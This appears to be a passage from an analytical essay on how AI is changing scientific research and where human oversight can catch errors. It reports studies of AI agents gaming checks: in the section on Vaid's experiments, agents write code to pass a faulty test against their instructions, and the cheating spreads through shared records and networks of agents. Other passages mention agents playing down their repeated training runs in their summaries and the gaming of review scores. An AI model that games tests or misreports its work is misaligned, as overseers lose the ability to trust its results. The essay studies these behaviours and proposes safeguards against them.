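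Bisht and colleagues place the weakness earlier, in the choice of problems. They argue that AI pulls scientists towards questions with plenty of data and an easy measure of success, and they compare this to the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. A laboratory with a good crystal generator, for example, will look for problems that suit it. More testing capacity would not correct this, because the extra tests would go to the same convenient questions.

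The table supports Bisht and colleagues to the extent that people chose the main question in every row. They also say that the shortcomings of current agents are inherent in how developers train and deploy them, so larger models and better tools will not be enough. One study they cite supports only part of this claim. It found that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the surrounding tools for only 1.5%. That is good reason to doubt that better tools will fix the problem, but it also suggests that better models might. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can flag a system's errors within seconds.

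Economists have a more general version of the bottleneck argument. In "weak links" models, every task is essential, so a shortage of one limits total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, where the elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is exactly one half, the paper's formula for output has the same form as the time-share formula above. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

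Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate by Jones that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if machines did it infinitely fast. The time-share formula gives the same result: 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation also speeds up the production of new ideas, which leads to more automation. Even so, growth accelerates slowly and explodes only once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. This would make the last stage that AI takes over matter more for the pace of science than the first.

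These models describe whole economies, and their numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI executives' large ones to this assumption about bottlenecks. The models also provide little information about which tasks will remain weak links.

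Agrawal and colleagues assume in their 2026 chapter that judgement will stay human for roughly the next ten years. They illustrate this partly with ARC, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In January 2026 the best systems scored 54.2% on its second version, ARC-AGI-2, compared with 60% for an individual person, and the economists expected a gap to persist across the wider range of tasks that need judgement. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the same version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Choosing a research problem is much less like a puzzle and has no answer key, but the assumption that judgement will stay human now needs better evidence than ARC.

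## Human oversight under each division of work

People can catch errors only in the stages they still see. A biologist who tests an AI system's hypotheses can reject any of them, while a mathematician who receives a Lean proof has little left to check except the theorem statement. AI and people divide research in four main ways, and a safeguard that works for one can be useless for another.

### AI proposes and people test

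In most laboratory biology that uses AI, a system such as Co-Scientist suggests a drug or a mechanism, and people run the experiment. People control which hypotheses are accepted as results, since each one must first pass their test. The danger is that the system suggests many poor hypotheses, because the share of hypotheses that pass and are actually true depends on the quality of the suggestions as well as the quality of the test.

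Suppose a team has 1,000 hypotheses, 2% of them true, and a test that passes 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. AI then gives the team 10,000 hypotheses, only 0.5% of them true, and the team uses the same test.

| | 1,000 hypotheses, 2% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 0.5% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 20 | 50 |
| True ones that pass | 18 | 45 |
| False ones that pass | 49 | about 498 |
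| All passes | 67 | about 543 |
| Share of passes that are true | 27% | 8% |
| Passes for each true one | 3.7 | 12.1 |

The longer list contains more real discoveries, but a laboratory can follow up only so many results. If it can follow up 67 passes and picks them at random, it gets 18 true ones from the shorter list and five or six from the longer one.

The example assumes that AI lowers the share of true hypotheses on the list. If that share were the same among the 10,000 hypotheses as among the 1,000, 27% of those that pass would still be true, and the team's only problem would be having 670 to follow up. Few laboratories know whether AI has lowered the share of true hypotheses on their own lists, because they see only the ones that the software ranked highest. A team could find out by putting a random sample of the AI's hypotheses, including low-ranked ones, through its full series of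 tests.

A second test helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. Retesting the 543 passes with such a test, at the same error rates, would leave about 65, of which 62% would be true. Repeating the same test does not correct errors built into it. Repeated X-ray measurements of A-Lab's lead and antimony compounds, for example, would still not have distinguished tin from antimony.

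It is cheaper to remove bad candidates before anyone tests them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that a filter should almost never discard a valid candidate, because valid ones are rare. They fix the share of valid candidates that the filter may wrongly reject, for example at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. The number of candidates that a person must review for each valid one is

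1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

where p is the share of candidates that are valid, r is the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and m is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. With p = 0.005, r = 0.95 and m = 0.1, the formula gives the 12.1 in the table.

One AI filter checks solutions in two steps before a person sees them. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in its parts. It then judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level mathematics questions, the filter rejected 58% of invalid solutions and no more than 5% of valid ones. Asking the same model for 16 verdicts on each whole solution and counting the votes rejected 36% of invalid solutions. Across all tests, the filter cut the number of invalid solutions reaching a person by 46% on average, and by 57% after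 further training.

If a filter did as well on the 10,000 hypotheses, the team would run about 4,200 tests instead of 10,000, and 17% of the passes would be true instead of 8%. That is optimistic for biology, because a wrong hypothesis about a cell may contain no mistake that a reader could find on paper, as they could in a proof. Nie and colleagues also set the filter's threshold on the same solutions they used to measure its performance, which inflates the absolute figures, though they treated the voting method the same way.

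People facing a backlog are also tempted to build on claims they have not checked. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the checks not yet done "verification debt". They propose that researchers stop at four points: when they pick a hypothesis, test a method, turn a result into a claim, and put the claim in a paper. At each point, the researcher states the claim exactly, looks for an objection that could change the decision, asks what else would explain the facts, and checks the evidence outside the conversation with the AI. The researcher then records whether to accept, revise, reject or defer the claim, and why, so that a rejected idea cannot return unnoticed.

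Overloaded scientists may not have time for the protocol that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose, and many already spend a good part of the hours that AI saves them checking its output. Celik and Al-Hashimi answer that the depth of the check should depend on the consequences of the decision and how easily the team can reverse it. They have not yet tested whether the protocol improves decisions.

### People propose and AI executes

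When people specify experiments and agents carry them out, people still control the research question but no longer see the runs that the agents discard.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works much like a new student. A person gives it a published paper and its code. The system lists the paper's weaknesses, proposes an improvement and writes the code for it. It then gets up to 50 attempts to beat the paper's result and moves on as soon as one succeeds.

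If none of the system's changes helps, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to beat the original by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts appears to beat it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Miyai and colleagues disclose the limit of 50, so their readers can allow for this, but a reader who saw only the winning run would mistake it for an improvement.

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to find the runs whose results were left out. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues audited, 20 had public code, 17 had public prompts, and nine had public random seeds or execution logs. Developers disclosed how they had selected the results for 16 systems, and reported a method for checking whether a result was new for only nine. Leaving out the systems that predate modern language models barely changes these shares.

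Ding and colleagues did not check in their audit whether the public code still runs. A second person reclassified ten of the systems from the abstracts alone. The two classifications agreed 90% of the time about which files were public but only 60% of the time about whether the developers had disclosed their selection, so the figure of 16 is uncertain.

Another team can rerun the winning method from the code, but only the log shows that 49 other attempts came first. Ding and colleagues list Jr. AI Scientist as having public code and a disclosed selection rule but no public logs. Complete logs are an old idea in this field. The project that produced Adam, a robot that studied yeast, recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so an outsider could trace each claim.

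The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a log because agents tend to leave out unflattering runs. In Epoch AI's first InnovationEval round, for example, both agents played down their repeated training runs. The software that starts the jobs can keep the log. Authors can then report the total number of runs beside the result, and a colleague can repeat the best run with new random seeds, which will usually shrink or erase a gain that came from luck.

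Keeping a full record takes effort, and a competitor could learn from a team's failures. But a journal could ask only for the number of runs, which would be enough to reveal most of the problem.

Reviewing logs afterward can't prevent harm that an experiment does while it runs, so some systems wait for human approval at individual steps. Ding and colleagues list two: CAMEO, which chooses measurements on new materials, and ChemCrow, a language model with chemistry tools. Approving every step becomes impractical at scale. At one minute each, a person would need 600 hours to approve the 36,000 recipes that GPT-5 tried on Ginkgo's robots, and would probably stop reading them long before the end.

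It is more practical for a chemist to set the permitted ingredients, quantities and temperatures in advance and require the agent to wait for a person's approval whenever a plan goes outside them. A-Lab's team did something similar when it excluded toxic and radioactive compounds before the robots started. Two permitted ingredients can still be dangerous together, so the chemist has to approve combinations as well as individual ingredients.

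Human approval also matters most at the point where a mistake becomes hard to undo. In an example from Celik and Al-Hashimi, AI proposes a robot controller that does well in simulation. The right time to stop and check it is before the team runs it on a real machine.

### AI does both against an exact check

In formal mathematics, AI can find a proof and Lean can check it, so nobody has to judge the reasoning. People still control the question and its formal statement.

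Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three things people mean by a verified proof: every step follows, the formal statement means what mathematicians meant, and the result matters. Lean checks only the first. They argue that when this check takes almost no effort, the burden moves to the other two, which depend on a fixed supply of expert readers.

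In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a person needed to read only the statements, about a quarter of 1% of the code. But the statement files contained 218 definitions of their own, often for notions that already have widely vetted definitions in Mathlib. A reader had to compare each new definition with the standard meaning.

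One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of an infinite group's structure survives in a related algebraic object. Its Lean statement ran to 223 lines with 22 definitions. A person could read that in an afternoon, but judging it requires knowing both the specialised algebra and Lean, and very few people know both. OpenAI's own files listed an agent as the reviewer.

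Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. The formal statement includes the standard form of that property, so Lean would not accept the proof if the groups lacked it, and other commentators found an apparent error in the critic's argument. The dispute was still going on four weeks later, and some participants settled it for themselves by asking language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi raise a different question for an expert, which is whether the file's definition of a second property covers enough cases.

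They contrast this with OpenAI's May counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had no Lean certificate, but five mathematicians published a short, checked version the same day. The comparison is unfair to Lean because the unit distance problem is about dots on a plane, and many more people can follow it. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of what Lean can do, and experts settled that in a day because its statement was already in Mathlib.

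Mistakes in a formal statement can be tiny. In 2017, a reader noticed that the formal version of the Kepler conjecture let a constant in an error term differ from one arrangement of spheres to the next, while the intended theorem needed one constant for all of them. The difference is like that between "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock". Lean and similar programs will check either statement without reporting an error.

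The appropriate safeguard is to agree on the formal statement before the AI starts work, use definitions from a shared library where available, and have named experts approve any other definitions. People then review the statement and definitions once, before they have a proof to defend.

AI could also check whether the formal statements match the original questions. Kallel and El Louadi reply that a mechanical check needs both the question and the statement in formal language, so somebody must first formalise the question, and that version may not match the original either. The checking therefore has to end in a judgement, which they conclude must be human. That does not quite follow, since a model can also compare a question with a statement and may become better at it than most people. But its verdict would still be an opinion, so relying on it would mean letting AI judge AI.

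### Whether anyone understands the result

People can be unable to use a result even when its statement and proof are correct. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) revive an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, criticised and reused its proof, and that a proof nobody reads never goes through that process. They call OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" and expect it to use up the attention mathematicians need to sort good results from bad.

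DeMillo and Lipton underrate how much people did around the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There was a social process, but in it people examined the statement and the checkers instead of the argument. DeMillo and Lipton's case is stronger for the argument itself, which hardly anyone could explain for some time.

Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs can be correct and original but miserable to read. Someone else then has to clean them up, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for solving the problem. Cohn compares this with Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the ABC conjecture. He argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to follow it.

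STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, has written rules that test for understanding directly. According to STOC, its last two editions drew about 800 submissions each, and AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding the field. The committee of 99 feared both too many papers to discuss and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions. For 2027 the rules are:

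- Each person may be an author of at most five submissions, and every author must be human and named.
- Authors must post the full paper publicly before the deadline.
- Authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes, in which at least one of them appears and explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, and authors must disclose any substantial use.

STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor video talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them has to give the talk.

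Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. If three people read each paper, that is about 50 papers for each committee member before outside reviewers help. A limit per person does not stop more people from submitting, though nobody can say how many papers would have arrived without it. A good video shows that someone can answer questions about the theorem, which Lean cannot check, but it does not show that the theorem is true.

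By contrast, NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track, which argue for a view, to be substantially written by people, with AI used only for tasks such as copy-editing. That rule suits essays better than theorems, because the author's own reasoning is most of what an essay offers. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes dividing submissions into tracks, and notes that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. If a conference used tracks to separate papers by how much AI contributed, it would depend on authors to report that honestly, and they would have a reason to understate it if one track carried more prestige.

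### AI does both and AI judges

When AI proposes an answer, tests it and also decides whether it passed, people control little beyond the goal and the rules. They no longer see errors that the AI makes in proposing an answer and repeats in judging it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a second model approves every true claim and catches 80% of the false ones. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, four false claims get through. But suppose ten of the false claims come from an assumption that both models share. The second model misses all ten, plus two of the other false claims, so 12 get through. Adding more models with the same assumption could catch those two, but none of them would catch the ten.

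The approved set would then have 92 claims. If a person tested 20 of them at random with an external check, such as a laboratory measurement, the chance of finding at least one false claim would be about 96%. The person would not find all 12, but would learn roughly how unreliable the judge was. Random sampling suits this division of work best because it requires far fewer tests than checking every claim and does not depend on what the judge noticed.

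Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on released models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

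When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, teams of agents shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not prevent other agents from cheating, because they had already seen it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record (34%) went on to cheat.

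The cheating carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

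Vaid's explanation is that acceptance works as permission, much as people break a rule more readily when they see others get away with it. Another possibility is that the agents just copied the only code that passed, since no honest solution could. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it accepted, which suggests that acceptance does work as permission, but most still copied it when the record labelled it rejected.

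The experiments exaggerate the danger in some respects. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the fault all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

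The results still suggest some simple precautions. Honest agents can post warnings. In one experiment, a single planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, one warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to two. Warnings have to come early, because they did much less once a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% still cheated. Teams can also start a new agent for each task. They can remove rejected work from the shared record instead of leaving it there with a label, though Vaid did not test this.

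Single agents are known to cheat, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did too. Research groups now run many agents that read one another's work, as Anthropic's did on a shared forum. Testing each agent alone would miss anything that spreads between them.

AI judges can still be useful. Nie and colleagues ran their two-step filter on 11 OpenAI preprints and found real mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed and OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions held after the papers were corrected. The filter identifies specific errors that an expert can check, which is a better use of a model than asking it for a verdict, because a score is much harder to check. An AI reviewer gave Jr. AI Scientist's papers 5.75 on average, against 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems, but Miyai and colleagues list gaming the review score as a risk of such systems, along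 with invented descriptions of work.

### More laboratories, more proof checking, clearer explanations or human choice of problems

People who want to change how research works mostly make one of four proposals, and each suits some of these divisions of work better than others.

Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that if AI makes hypotheses easy to generate, public money should move from ideas to the instruments that test them, such as powerful microscopes and particle accelerators. No single university would use these enough to justify buying them. Shared instruments also spread the risk, because each can test many hypotheses and the funder does not have to guess which is right. The essay, whose author works in philanthropy, adds that China is building more than 90 large research facilities.

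The base-rate example shows the weakness of this proposal. A team with ten times the capacity that spends it all on a worse list gets about 498 false passes instead of 49. The extra capacity does more good if the team uses part of it to retest the passes by a different method. Republic of Science's own example also shows the need to choose as well as build. Astronomers have long had more ideas than telescopes, and they meet every ten years to agree on which instruments to build.

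Making proof checking standard would help most where AI already does both jobs. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, would rather build new infrastructure for AI than force its proofs into journals, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. His examples include large challenges in which a proof assistant checks the solutions, and libraries of rough machine-made proofs that people then improve. This would keep unchecked papers away from referees, though they would still have to check the 218 definitions.

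It would do little for other sciences. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that physics relies on consistency and repeatable experiments, biology on laboratory tests and medicine on clinical trials, so no single method can check everything. He recommends automated checks wherever possible and human judgement elsewhere. That is sensible, but it leaves open how to prevent a backlog of work awaiting human judgement.

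Companies could also train models to explain their results well, but they have little incentive to do so, because a correct proof of a famous conjecture makes news whether or not anyone can understand it. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which warns that the companies' goals have diverged from those of mathematicians.

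Lean can check a proof's correctness in seconds, but no comparable tool measures clarity, which makes it hard to train models to explain proofs clearly. Human readers are slow and expensive. Model readers are quick, but a model trained on their judgments may learn to write text that sounds clear to other models. A fairer measure might be whether mathematicians who have read an explanation can use its main idea on a different problem. Shortening proofs is already getting easier. People using Claude cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a small fraction of its length within days, although a shorter proof is not always clearer.

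The last proposal is that humans keep choosing the problems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that most true theorems have no practical use and matter only because people value them. Now that machines can prove theorems on demand, deciding which ones are worth having becomes a central part of a mathematician's job. AI could help explore and assess questions, but in his view it cannot decide what matters to people.

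This argument is strongest for pure mathematics. In medicine, the goal is usually settled because patients want to get better, and a model might one day be better than doctors at picking research to achieve it. People would still have to decide whose illness comes first. Leaving the formal choice of topics to people may also protect less than it seems to, since scientists who use AI already work on a narrower range of topics, even though they choose them themselves. A funder could guard against this by recording who first suggested each project and reserving some money for questions with little existing data.

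Braverman also wants many people outside universities to know enough mathematics to question what machines tell them, so that government and industry don't have to take automated answers on trust. By his figures the cost is modest, since the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Critics could reply that this protects jobs. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, one of the Oxford mathematicians who worked with DeepMind on knots, offers a way to distinguish protecting understanding from protecting jobs. He would protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but would not leave problems unsolved merely to preserve a familiar way of working.

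The hard part of human oversight is training people to do it. Cohn argues that nobody comes to understand mathematics deeply without working through it, which is why students do problem sets and write dissertations. If AI does the problems that used to train students, universities will have to reserve some for students, even when a machine could solve them in minutes. Someone who has never struggled with a proof is unlikely to notice that a formal statement has a constant in the wrong place.
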